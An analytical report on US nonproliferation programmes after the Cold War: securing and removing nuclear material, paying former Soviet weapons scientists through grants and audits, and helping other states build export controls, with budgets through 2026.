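The table gives the main groups of sites, using figures from Nikitin and Woolf.

| Sites | What they held | US funding, fiscal years 2002–2012 |
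|---|---|---|
| 11 in the weapons complex of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company | About 500 tonnes of weapons-usable material | $765 million |
| 18 civilian sites, mainly research institutes | About 40 tonnes | $447 million |
| 50 naval sites, for warheads and reactor fuel | About 60 tonnes and 4,000 warheads | $368 million |
| 25 sites of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Missile warheads | $675 million |

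Protecting a tonne of material cost about $11 million at a civilian site, compared with $1.5 million in the weapons complex. The civilian material was spread over many small institutes, each of which needed its own doors, alarms and guards. The Energy Department therefore spent another $243 million moving material to fewer sites and converting it into forms less useful for weapons. Congress provided around $6.4 billion for the wider programme between fiscal years 1993 and 2014, a total that includes the years before 2002 and related work such as radiation detectors at borders.

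### Removing uranium and converting reactors

Removing uranium from a building ends the need to guard it there. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium to research reactors around the world, many of them at universities and institutes with light security. In 2004 the US Energy Department created the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which returned this fuel to the country that had supplied it and converted reactors to low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb.

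Converting a reactor to less enriched fuel is difficult partly because the new fuel has to fit into the same core. A core designed for uranium enriched to 90 per cent needs about four and a half times as much uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent to hold the same amount of uranium-235. Engineers therefore have to develop denser fuel, and the operator has to accept months of disruption and perhaps weaker performance.

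By May 2014 the initiative had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 49 reactors in 25 countries. It had removed 4,100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for about 160 bombs at 25 kilograms each, a common rule of thumb for uranium. Budget figures in Nikitin and Woolf add up to about $630 million for conversion and $1.06 billion for removal between fiscal years 2007 and 2013. The removal figure also covers radioactive sources, such as those in old medical equipment.

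The initiative removed all the highly enriched uranium from 23 places, including Ukraine, which gave up its last stocks in 2012. A physics institute in Kharkiv that had held some of that uranium came under Russian shelling in 2022. Locks and alarms might not have protected the uranium in a war zone, and evacuating it would have been very difficult.

### Buying weapons uranium for power stations

The largest reduction in weapons-usable uranium came from a commercial deal. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons material over twenty years, under the Megatons to Megawatts programme. Russia first diluted, or "down-blended", the uranium until it was suitable for power stations. One kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, mixed with 29 kilograms at 1.5 per cent, gives 30 kilograms at about 4.5 per cent. A thief would need an enrichment plant to make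 the diluted uranium usable in weapons again.

The original price estimate was $12 billion, several times the cost of dismantling the missiles. But American power companies bought the fuel, so most of the money did not have to come from Congress. The last shipment left Russia in 2013. By then the programme had eliminated enough uranium for about 20,000 bombs, at 25 kilograms each, and supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity.

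Russia had a financial reason to finish the work, which it often lacked when the United States paid for fences. But by 2008 Russia could earn more from selling ordinary reactor fuel than from diluting weapons uranium, so it had a financial reason not to make a second deal.

### Securing pathogen collections

Biological material is harder to protect by counting, because a thief can grow more from a trace of a bacterial culture, and a laboratory could lose that much without any measurable change in its stock. Many dangerous pathogens also occur in nature. CTR projects therefore combined physical security with public health work. They moved collections from scattered institutes into fewer, safer laboratories and built stations to detect outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate.

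The programme planned 36 of these stations in Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan by 2012. A December 2004 agreement provided $30 million over two fiscal years for Kazakhstan alone. Biological work later expanded to Africa and Southeast Asia and took up nearly 60 per cent of the Defense Department's CTR request for fiscal year 2014, or roughly $300 million.

The main gap was in Russia, which never gave the United States full information about its biological weapons complex or full access to it. The two governments also had no implementing agreement for biological projects. GAO explains that the Defense Department therefore had to work through a science centre in Moscow that funded former weapons researchers, and that the department limited the kinds of projects it started.

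### What a count of secured sites shows

In 2006 the White House budget office rated CTR "effective", its highest grade. *Detailed Information on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Assessment* gives the programme 100 per cent for purpose, planning and management, and 84 per cent for results. The programme's "long-term outcomes" include the number of missiles and launchers eliminated, warhead storage sites upgraded and disease monitoring stations built. By 2007 the programme had upgraded 15 of a planned 24 storage sites and built 13 monitoring stations against a target of 15.

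Only the missile count comes close to measuring an outcome, while the other two measure outputs. A count of upgraded sites is good evidence that contractors finished their work, and stronger doors and new alarms very probably made theft harder. But the count does not show whether guards respond to the alarms, whether staff can get round them, or whether the upgraded sites were the ones most at risk.

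How much a programme reduces the risk of theft depends on which buildings it secures as well as how many. Suppose 100 buildings each have a 0.5 per cent chance of a theft every year, and a programme upgrades 80 of them, cutting the risk in each by nine-tenths. The expected number of thefts falls from 0.5 a year to 0.14, a reduction of 72 per cent. Now suppose the host refuses access to the 20 worst buildings, which have a 2 per cent risk each, while the other 80 have a risk of only 0.125 per cent each. The expected number is again 0.5 at the start, but upgrading those 80 cuts it only to 0.41, or by 18 per cent, even though the programme's scorecard would still list 80 secured buildings.

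Lack of access was a problem in Russia, where some parts of the weapons complex remained closed. The United States also chose not to help at operational sites, where Russia kept warheads ready for use, because it did not want to strengthen Russia's nuclear forces.

Mock thefts by a team with inside knowledge, or surprise checks of inventory against records, would provide better evidence. These tests require more access than a construction project does, and officials at the most secretive sites are the least likely to allow them.

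### Facilities that nobody used

The Defense Department's worst failures involved rocket fuel. In 1993 Russia asked for help disposing of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel, from missiles it was scrapping. Russian officials said their storage tanks were full and the country's commercial space programme could not use the fuel. The Defense Department spent about $95 million on a disposal plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. In January 2002, when the plant was almost ready for testing, the Russian space agency revealed that nearly all the heptyl had gone to commercial space launches.

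The implementing agreement had not required Russia to supply any heptyl or to let Americans inspect the tanks. The mistake was expensive but probably did little harm to security, since the fuel was gone and Russia was still scrapping the missiles.

A second project, for burning solid-fuel rocket motors, cost almost $100 million without producing a building. Residents of Perm opposed the plant, so in 1998 the project moved to Votkinsk, where residents also protested. American managers did not list the land permit as a risk until April 2002, and the regional government refused it in January 2003. The department had also awarded a single contract for both design and construction, which made it harder to stop the project early and limit the loss.

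GAO traces both failures partly to vacancies, from 1998 to 2003, in key posts at the office that was supposed to oversee CTR projects. Policy staff with no experience running large contracts filled in. After 2003 the department appointed new managers, wrote down each government's duties and divided projects into phases, so it could stop after one without paying for the next. In 2003 it also decided against destroying SS-24 missile motors in Ukraine because it judged the Ukrainian method too risky. Ukraine later built its own plant for the work, and the United States bought the empty casings.

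GAO concluded that management had improved, and 24 of the 30 officials it questioned agreed that the new system helped. But the officials were assessing their own programme, and there was little independent evidence. By June 2005 the department had finished 77 projects but had not formally reviewed any of them afterwards. GAO had recommended such reviews in 2001, and the department had agreed to them. GAO later repeated the advice, yet the following year the White House gave the department the top score for management.

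### Access and the role of scientists

American contracting rules require the Defense Department to check how a recipient uses its equipment, but Russian law treats the design and security of nuclear weapons facilities as state secrets. The two sides never fully reconciled these positions. The United States spent about $335 million on a storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, and finished it in December 2003. GAO found that after more than ten years of talks, the governments still had no agreement that would let Americans confirm what Russia put inside. The building could protect the material from thieves, but the United States could not be sure that Russia would never use it in new weapons.

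Work on nuclear materials had begun more informally. In the early 1990s, American weapons laboratories paid for joint projects with Russian laboratories from their directors' discretionary budgets. Scientists on both sides understood the technical problems and came to trust each other. Combined US funding for nuclear material security rose from about $41 million in fiscal year 1995 to $99 million in 1996, and the Energy Department took over the whole budget the following year.

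Progress then slowed, which Talmadge attributes mainly to growing bureaucratic control in both countries. Talmadge thinks the work had gone best when officials set goals and secured funding while scientists drew up the technical plans and supervised them on site. In the late 1990s, officials in Washington took over more decisions, and Russia's security services became more involved at the sites.

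The explanation is plausible, but other causes are hard to rule out. Relations between the two governments were also getting worse, and the remaining sites were often the most sensitive. Many of the interviews behind the explanation were with Americans from the laboratories and the Energy Department, some of whom had lost influence in the change.

In February 2005 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed in Bratislava to speed up the work, and the two countries finished most of the planned upgrades at warhead sites by the end of 2008. Strong presidential support could evidently open up sites that had been closed for years. This is consistent with Talmadge's view that officials and scientists both have a role, but it is evidence against blaming government control as such.

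### Upkeep and Russia's withdrawal

Sensors fail, locks wear out and trained guards leave, so a secured site needs money every year. The Energy Department's budget for Russian naval sites fell to $13.2 million in fiscal year 2008, when most of the construction was complete, but rose to about $34 million in 2010, largely to pay for training and maintenance. The department also had to replace some of the equipment it had installed.

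Donors hope the host country will take over security costs, but a site manager with a small budget may prefer to spend it on research or wages. The manager may also see the threat of theft as an American worry. Programme staff tried to deal with this by helping Russia write security regulations, train inspectors and set up regional repair centres. Congress spent $587 million on this work between fiscal years 2002 and 2012.

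The umbrella agreement ended before anyone could tell whether this had worked. In mid-2012 the United States offered to extend it on mostly the same terms as in 1992. Russian officials objected that Americans could inspect Russian sites without granting similar access in the United States. In June 2013 Russia's defence ministry took over responsibility for the upgraded warhead stores, and American teams stopped visiting them.

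The Energy Department's work with Rosatom continued after the umbrella agreement ended, but Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 weakened support for the work in both governments. The House of Representatives voted to block its funding unless Russian forces left Ukraine, and late that year Russia told the United States that it would end most of the remaining joint work at Russian nuclear sites. In 2016 Russia withdrew from an agreement on converting its research reactors.

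The missiles that workers cut up and the warhead uranium that American power stations used as fuel cannot be turned back into weapons. How useful the alarms and accounting systems are now depends on how well Russia has maintained them, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

### Budgets and reach in 2026

The Defense Department's CTR account received $282.8 million for fiscal year 2026, according to a spending record from the Office of Management and Budget (2026). That is 44 per cent less than Congress authorised for 2012, before allowing for inflation. The department, now also called the Department of War, lists CTR as one of nine categories of foreign security cooperation in its *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*. Even in 2013, about half of its CTR spending was outside the former Soviet Union.

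The Energy Department has two main programmes for nuclear materials. Global Material Security, which works to secure sites and stop smuggling, has $525 million for 2026. Material Management and Minimization, which removes uranium and converts reactors, has $328 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). That is about a third less than the $496 million it had in fiscal year 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*). Its plans still include converting or shutting down research reactors (Department of Energy, 2025).

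The three budgets total about $1.14 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of the $1.05 trillion that *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) gives as the national defence total for the year. Some of the money is spent in the United States. Global Material Security, for example, pays to replace American blood irradiators that contain caesium chloride, a radioactive powder that terrorists could spread with a conventional explosive.

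For fiscal year 2027 the administration has asked for 26 per cent less for Global Material Security, 19 per cent less for Material Management and Minimization, and 35 per cent more for work on American nuclear warheads. It says that Global Material Security can keep using money that Congress added in 2026. That money could cover a temporary cut, but not a prolonged one.

Iran could become the next large task. At hearings in April and May 2026, senators asked how the Energy Department's nuclear agency could help end Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's staff know how to package enriched uranium and fly it out of a country, but they have nearly always done so at the invitation of that country's government.

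## Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

Searching engineers as they leave a weapons site can catch stolen uranium, but it cannot stop them leaving with their knowledge. The Soviet Union had trained tens of thousands of people to develop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in the 1990s the pay of many of them collapsed. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, describes conditions in 1996 at Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre. Staff had gone more than five months without pay, and the director, Vladimir Nechai, took his own life in despair at being unable to help them.

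### Selling knowledge without shipping anything

Western governments feared that some of these people would sell what they knew. *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology, collects the cases known at the time. Iran reportedly offered former biological weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, when Russian institutes often failed to pay even senior staff their average salary of $100. Most refused, but Russian scientists told the New York Times that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran.

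Experts who stayed in Russia could still be dangerous. They could work for a foreign weapons project, sell documents, advise a client by email (which the article calls "moonlighting by modem"), or train foreign students at their own institutes. In 1998 the director of a Russian plant disease institute led a delegation to Tehran and, according to the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, gave the Iranians information on using plant pathogens to destroy crops.

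US export rules can treat even showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But an expert who is secretly selling advice is unlikely to apply for a licence, and customs officers have no shipment to inspect. Much of what an experienced weapons designer has to offer is also tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. A designer's sense of which methods fail would be hard to describe on a control list, unlike equipment such as a pump.

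Many people had something to sell. In a RAND Corporation study, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argue that the threat extended beyond scientists to skilled technicians, retirees and key support staff. Once the police state that had isolated these people was gone, Western governments offered them paid civilian work.

### How a grant worked

The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding projects in 1994. A sister organisation, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, opened in Kyiv. Scientists proposed civilian research in teams that had to include some weapons researchers, and the donor governments chose which projects to fund. In the late 1990s a grant from the Moscow centre typically paid a scientist $400 to $700 a month, several times a normal salary but far less than the Iranian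 offers. Gerber and Ball report in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (2008) that by December 2007 the centre had spent $785.2 million on 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants. That averages about $11,300 per participant.

The US Energy Department started its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, in 1994. It paid scientists in the short term and tried to create lasting private-sector jobs for them. GAO's 2007 audit of the programme, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, describes how a project moved from proposal to payment.

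A scientist at one of the department's national laboratories usually wrote the proposal, sometimes on the initiative of a foreign institute or an American company. The proposal listed the intended participants and classified each as having direct experience with weapons of mass destruction, experience with the underlying technology, or neither. The department's rules required at least 60 per cent of participants to have relevant experience from before 1991.

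Many early projects had no commercial partner. Later the Energy Department approved a project only after an American company had joined and agreed to match the government's contribution, in cash or in staff time and equipment. An industry association judged whether the research was likely to lead to something people would buy. A board of laboratory representatives, the department and other agencies then reviewed the proposal. With later checks and audits included, a project could go through ten stages of review.

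To get paid, participants declared their weapons experience on a form. The Moscow centre's version had codes for particular skills, such as missile guidance or the design of detonators. The institute's director certified the declaration, followed by the ministry in charge of the institute. After the team delivered its work and sent an invoice, one of the science centres or an American research foundation paid the participants, tax-free, into their personal bank accounts. Their employers therefore never handled the salary money, though institutes could receive funds for equipment and overheads.

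The money passed through as many as seven offices on its way from Washington. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited had waited three months to a year to be paid. This was a serious fault because the programme was for people who were short of money. In September 2007 the programme held about $30 million in unspent funds, more than Congress had given it for the year.

Problems with commercial partners and the loss of staff caused further delays. One partner went bankrupt, and the project's organisers needed two years to find another. A larger company bought a second partner and lost interest in the research, which then sat idle for three or four years. A software project fell more than six months behind, mostly because key Russian staff had left for better-paid jobs elsewhere. They found these jobs without help from the programme, which had hoped to find similar ones for them.

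### From new jobs to "engagement"

In 1998 the Energy Department added the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which tried to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities and help Russia shrink its weapons complex. Its early projects included community development and low-tech jobs open to any resident. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* says that the managers, short of money and facing Russian security restrictions, then concentrated on a few key projects, which failed. The two governments did not renew the underlying agreement, and the initiative ended in September 2006.

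The science centres and Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention lasted longer, but they also found it hard to create jobs. They increasingly measured success by how many scientists they had "engaged", meaning how many had taken part in a project. By that measure they reached tens of thousands of people, but the number of new jobs never exceeded a few thousand. Younger scientists who expected to stay in the weapons complex were also easier to engage, but they were less of a worry than older specialists whose pay had collapsed and whose skills were not in demand in the new economy.

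Still, a temporary grant can be useful if the danger is also temporary. Many of the officials GAO interviewed at Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the programme had been particularly helpful during the financial difficulties of the late 1990s. A grant that kept a scientist in the country through those years may have succeeded even if no permanent job followed.

### A survey of 602 scientists

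Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, used a survey to try to find out whether the grants made Russian scientists less willing to sell their knowledge, which participant counts cannot show. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian survey firm interviewed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied.

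In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber reported that about a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, which American officials then called "rogue states", to work in their field. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture by Ball, gives the figures as 21 per cent overall, 12 per cent among those who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among those who had not. In a conference paper with the same title, Ball and Gerber concluded that Western grants reduced willingness to go and that Russian grants did not.

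Russian and Western grants may have had different effects because the Russian grants were relatively small. Western grants also gave scientists foreign colleagues and the hope of more work with them, which they could lose by going to North Korea. If the difference was due to size, Russia could have achieved the same effect by paying more, but it could not easily have replaced Western programmes if the contacts mattered.

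Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Past weapons-related research made no difference. This raises doubts about how much effort programmes put into checking weapons backgrounds, although a weapons designer who is as willing to leave as any other physicist has more dangerous knowledge to sell.

Gerber and Ball's survey also asked about professional ethics. Seventy-one per cent of respondents thought scientists had a duty to serve Russia's interests, and 62 per cent wanted the government to control which scientists could work abroad. But a third agreed that scientists had the right to work on military projects for any country they chose.

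#### Did the grants cause the difference?

Grants did not go to scientists at random. Recipients may have had better foreign contacts or stronger research records, and therefore less reason to consider working in Iran. Suppose the grants had no effect, but only 5 per cent of scientists with good contacts would consider working in a rogue state, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. If 72 per cent of grant recipients and 20 per cent of the others had good contacts, the survey would have produced the same figures: 12 per cent for recipients and 25 per cent for the others. Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap, but weaker selection could easily explain part of it.

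Rejected applicants are a fairer comparison group than people who never applied, because they had also wanted Western money. But there were only about 70 of them, and the 25 per cent figure combines the two groups.

The sample also left out the people who worried Western governments most. The nuclear ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so they surveyed "open" ones, which did civilian and some military research. All of these institutes had received money from the Moscow centre. Some evidence about the missing group comes from a Carnegie report, described by RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, in which at least some nuclear and missile scientists said they would like to work outside Russia. In 2004 Ball and Gerber surveyed 600 scientists at eleven closed biological institutes, but they had to hire the institutes' own employees as interviewers. Respondents may have been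 reluctant to tell a colleague that they would consider working for Iran, and Gerber and Ball left these interviews out of their 2008 analysis.

Even at the open institutes, the interviewers had to replace 130 of the scientists they first selected because those scientists were working abroad or in distant places. Most may have been in Germany or the United States, but a survey of scientists still working at their institutes misses anyone who has already left to work in Iran.

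#### Would they really have gone?

Telling an interviewer that you would consider a job does not commit you to taking it, and respondents were thinking about work in their own field, which might have been peaceful. Actual sales of weapons knowledge seem to have been much rarer. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. The main Soviet organisation for developing biological weapons under civilian cover had about 9,000 scientists and engineers. A fifth of them would be 1,800 people, but the newspaper reports of scientists going to Iran mentioned at least five. Secret sales would not appear in such reports, but the gap is too large to treat the survey's 21 per cent as a forecast.

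The researchers' institutional ties also matter. The State Department, which managed American participation in the science centres, paid for the survey. The Moscow centre wrote to institute directors asking them to cooperate and supplied the names of applicants and grant recipients. Ball's employer, Lawrence Livermore, ran projects under Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. The findings suited the sponsor because they implied that the danger persisted and that the programmes were reducing it.

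Gerber and Ball say that officials never pressed them to shape the results, and they acknowledge the survey's limitations. But the interviewers told respondents that they were evaluating Western programmes. Grant recipients therefore had a reason to sound reliable, while scientists without grants might have hoped that talk of leaving would bring in more money. Either motive would have exaggerated the effect of the grants. The grants probably reduced the share of scientists willing to leave, but by less than the raw difference of 13 percentage points.

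### Who the money reached

Five years after the survey, GAO examined whether the people paid under Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention were weapons scientists. The Energy Department said it had supported more than 16,770 people. GAO reviewed payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants and found that 3,472 of them, or 54 per cent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. In 58 of the 97 projects, fewer than 60 per cent of participants had the experience that the department's rules required.

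The money was somewhat more concentrated on weapons scientists than the headcount was. Participants who claimed no weapons experience received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out, or about $2,900 each, compared with roughly $5,000 each for the rest.

The people on a project's payroll could be quite different from those in its proposal. A project to find useful biological compounds listed 27 participants and eventually paid 152. In Ukraine, the department checked the backgrounds of 18 people for a project on straw-fired boilers. The project later paid 24 people, only five of whom had been on the original list.

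The auditors also found 972 participants born in 1970 or later, who were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed and so are unlikely to have worked on its weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes said the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. GAO objected that the grants might be prolonging the risk by helping weapons institutes renew their staff. The Energy Department replied that its rules allowed younger participants and that some projects needed them to succeed. Officials at Lawrence Livermore added that older scientists could pass weapons expertise on to younger colleagues. This is a reason to worry about young scientists at weapons institutes, but the same argument could justify paying almost anyone who works at such an institute for as long as it exists.

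The department also disputed the main finding. It said that its payment records for all projects showed that most participants had weapons experience, and that GAO had picked its sample by judgement, so the results could not represent the whole programme. GAO doubted that the department had analysed all those records in the short time it had to respond. Both sets of figures could be right, however. The 97 projects covered 38 per cent of everyone the programme said it had supported, so a majority overall would have weapons experience if just over 52 per cent of the remaining participants did. A bare majority would still fall short of the department's 60 per cent rule. From fiscal year 2000, Congress had also barred the programme from supplementing the pay of scientists and engineers who had never worked on such weapons or the missiles to deliver them.

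Some participants may have hidden secret work, so the forms may undercount weapons scientists. The Russian government refused to hand over résumés, and three American laboratory officials said it was illegal under Russian law to ask participants about their backgrounds. The Energy Department therefore relied heavily on what its laboratory experts knew about their foreign colleagues, which was reasonable but not always reliable. One laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project employed former biological weapons scientists, until its Russian leader told the auditors that the institute had never done such research. The department cancelled the project the same month.

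### The 2,790 jobs

The Energy Department also credited the programme with 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. It took the figure from a survey of companies and institutes and did not check their answers. One company official estimated the number of jobs by dividing what the company spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer. GAO reviewed 48 of the 50 projects behind the total and could not confirm many of the jobs, and it found that at least 898 were part-time.

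A project on thorium, a possible nuclear fuel, had supposedly created 510 jobs, but a separate Energy Department contract had paid for more than 400 of them. When the auditors visited, no more than 12 people still worked on the project. At another institute, officials could account for at most 160 of the 350 reported jobs.

The department said it later confirmed all 350, and that the auditors had declined further documents. GAO answered that the institute's officials were not the source of the figure and could not vouch for jobs elsewhere. It added that the department had not shown it the new evidence. On part-time jobs, the department argued that what matters is whether a former weapons scientist has civilian work. But someone who spends two days a week at a private company may spend the other three designing weapons, so a part-time job is weaker evidence that they have left weapons work.

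By late 2007 the programme had spent about $309 million, or roughly $111,000 per job even if all 2,790 jobs were real. The money also supported thousands of scientists during the research.

### Institutes that also worked for Iran

Some of the Russian institutes that received American money were also supplying expertise and technology for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr, in Iran. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* describes a congressional hearing in February 2008 at which members asked whether the American programme was indirectly helping Iran. Samuel Bodman, the Energy Secretary, said it was not "enhancing" Iran's nuclear programme and that scientists were paid only when they delivered a product. When asked, he did not know whether some of the money went towards an institute's overheads.

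Bodman's ignorance on that point weakened the defence. Paying scientists personally stops an institute from diverting their wages, but contributing to its heating bill frees money for other work. But Bushehr was a civilian power station, and the Arms Control Association considers it inaccurate to say, as some critics did, that the United States was funding Iran's weapons programme. A ban on every institute with Iranian contracts would also have excluded the scientists Iran could most easily recruit, because they already knew Iranian officials.

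### When to stop

Russia was much richer by 2007 than in 1994. Its economy had grown by about 6 per cent a year since 1998. Of the 22 institutes GAO visited, 14 said they paid salaries regularly, had more funding and saw little risk of staff leaving for countries of concern. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency said the American programme was no longer relevant.

The State Department had already planned for this. It assessed each institute that received money from the science centres and "graduated" those that no longer needed it. It considered, among other factors, whether the institute could pay salaries regularly and attract other funding. The Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre in Moscow, graduated in fiscal year 2003.

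The Energy Department had no such criteria. Since 2003 it had funded six new projects at the Kurchatov Institute and a related company, and in 2007 it was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had graduated. It argued that Russia's recovery was uneven and that foreign governments might still try to recruit particular experts. It had also started work in Iraq and Libya, which a senior official described as a way to keep the programme relevant. Libya continued to pay its own former weapons scientists. The department had spent $934,000 on projects there by May 2007, and 97 per cent of it went to American laboratories.

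When to stop funding an institute depends on why scientists sell their knowledge. If poverty is the main cause, the State Department's criteria are sensible, because an institute that pays its staff has removed most of the danger. The criteria are less useful if a foreign government offers a few valuable experts a fortune each. A solvent institute can still employ a resentful specialist, and its retired staff may be poor. But small research grants are unlikely to outbid a determined government, so this kind of recruitment is a better reason for counter-intelligence than for more grants.

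Ball and Gerber proposed a stricter test in their conference paper, under which the United States would stay involved until former weapons scientists could find support from competitive, privately funded civilian projects. Because governments pay for most basic research, few physicists anywhere could meet that standard, and applying it could have kept the programmes going indefinitely.

President Dmitry Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would withdraw from the Moscow centre, and the government later said it would leave by 2015. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* explains that Russian officials disliked the centre's tax-free status and feared espionage. They also thought its work was done, because most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died. Russian scientists had strongly supported the centre, but they had lost much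 of their political influence to the security services. Some Western critics also welcomed the end of the spending. One told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that supporting weapons institutes had probably cancelled out any good the aid had done.

### The centres now

The Moscow centre moved to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, around the time Russia left. It now works mainly with countries in Central Asia and the Caucasus on nuclear, chemical and biological safety and security. This includes training laboratory staff and preparing for disease outbreaks. Few of the people it works with are old enough to have built Soviet weapons.

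The centre in Kyiv stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and has helped Ukrainian scientists continue their research. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the centre. Ukraine still has nuclear engineers and missile designers, and the war has again left many of its scientists with damaged laboratories and uncertain pay.

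## Helping other states control their own exports

Centrifuge parts and AI servers, unlike the knowledge in a scientist's head, have to pass through ports and airports, where customs officers work for their own governments. On 5 June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport inspected a shipment labelled "computer components" in the free trade zone, where goods can wait for their next flight without formally entering the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, bound for another Asian country.

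### Why a licence depends on the countries in between

An American licence can forbid re-export, and BIS can punish a company that ignores the ban. But American inspectors cannot open a crate in Kuala Lumpur unless Malaysia agrees. If Malaysian law allowed the re-export, Malaysian officers would have no grounds to hold the crate, even if they knew what was in it.

Strategic trade controls are a country's laws, licensing office and customs enforcement for sensitive exports, transit and brokering. Transit means goods pass through the country on their way elsewhere. Brokering means arranging a sale between two other countries, so the goods may never enter the broker's country. Many countries that make nothing sensitive still have busy ports or trading companies that smugglers can use.

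Smugglers can also change their route. Suppose they can use any of three airports, and officers at each catch 5 per cent of illegal shipments. A training programme raises that to 40 per cent at one airport. Smugglers who hear about it will move to the other two, where 95 per cent will still get through. Helping one country is therefore worth much less if its neighbours remain easy to smuggle through. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, reviewed nearly a decade of American help to the former Soviet states. They found that the Turkmenistan–Iran and Russia–Kazakhstan borders and Ukraine's Black Sea ports were still relatively unguarded.

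### Building a control system

Assistance often starts with foreign lawyers and licensing officials helping to draft a law that makes it a crime to export listed items without a permit. Most countries base the list on an existing one. The law also needs a "catch-all" clause, which covers unlisted items when the exporter knows or suspects that they will go into a weapon. Russia introduced such a clause in January 1998 and included it in its export control law the next year, partly because of its talks with American officials.

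The country then needs a licensing office whose staff can judge applications. They may have to decide whether a valve is suitable for a dairy or for a uranium enrichment plant, and few civil servants can do that alone. The US Energy Department therefore tried to build groups of technical experts in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan who could advise their governments, as the American national laboratories advise the US government. It also paid for licensing officials to learn English so they could deal with foreign colleagues.

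Companies also have to know the rules, since licensing works only if they apply for licences. The US Commerce Department hired a Russian non-governmental organisation, the Center for Export Controls, to hold seminars and provide software for checking sales. Representatives of more than 400 firms had attended the seminars by autumn 1999.

The United States supplied customs officers with equipment ranging from gloves to X-ray vans. It also brought officers from six former Soviet states to an American laboratory to practise on simulated smuggling cases. Donors don't always choose where the equipment goes. American officials wanted radiation detectors on Russia's southern borders and in the Far East, to catch material on its way to the Middle East, South Asia or North Korea. Russian officials wanted them on the Chinese border, to keep radioactive waste out.

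Prosecution is the hardest part for an outsider to help with. The FBI and the Defense Department trained police and helped draft laws, but only the host government can decide to prosecute one of its own companies, which may be a large employer or state-owned.

### The American, European and UN programmes

The State Department took over funding for export control assistance to the former Soviet states in fiscal year 1996. Its programme is now called Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS). According to *Export Control and Related Border Security*, a programme description from the White House Office of Management and Budget, EXBS trains border and police officers, equips ports to screen cargo, helps governments set up licensing authorities and explains the rules to companies.

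EXBS had around $60 million a year in the early 2010s and worked in more than 50 countries. The United States spent $335 million on one storage building at Mayak, enough to fund EXBS for more than five years at that rate. EXBS is one of several programmes in its State Department bureau. *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy* (Ford, 2018) put the annual budget for all of the bureau's work with foreign partners at about $250 million.

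The European Union began similar work with pilot projects in the mid-2000s and now calls it the Partner-to-Partner programme, or P2P. The programme sends licensing and customs officials from member states to advise their counterparts abroad. Germany's export licensing office, BAFA, has run much of the work on dual-use goods. European advisers can offer partners the EU's own control list, which combines the lists of the main supplier groups into one document and is updated regularly.

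The UN Security Council made such controls compulsory in April 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540. It did so after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through companies in several countries. The resolution requires every state to have "appropriate effective" laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials away from terrorists and other non-state actors. These laws must include controls on exports, transit, transshipment (moving goods from one ship or aircraft to another on the way) and re-export.

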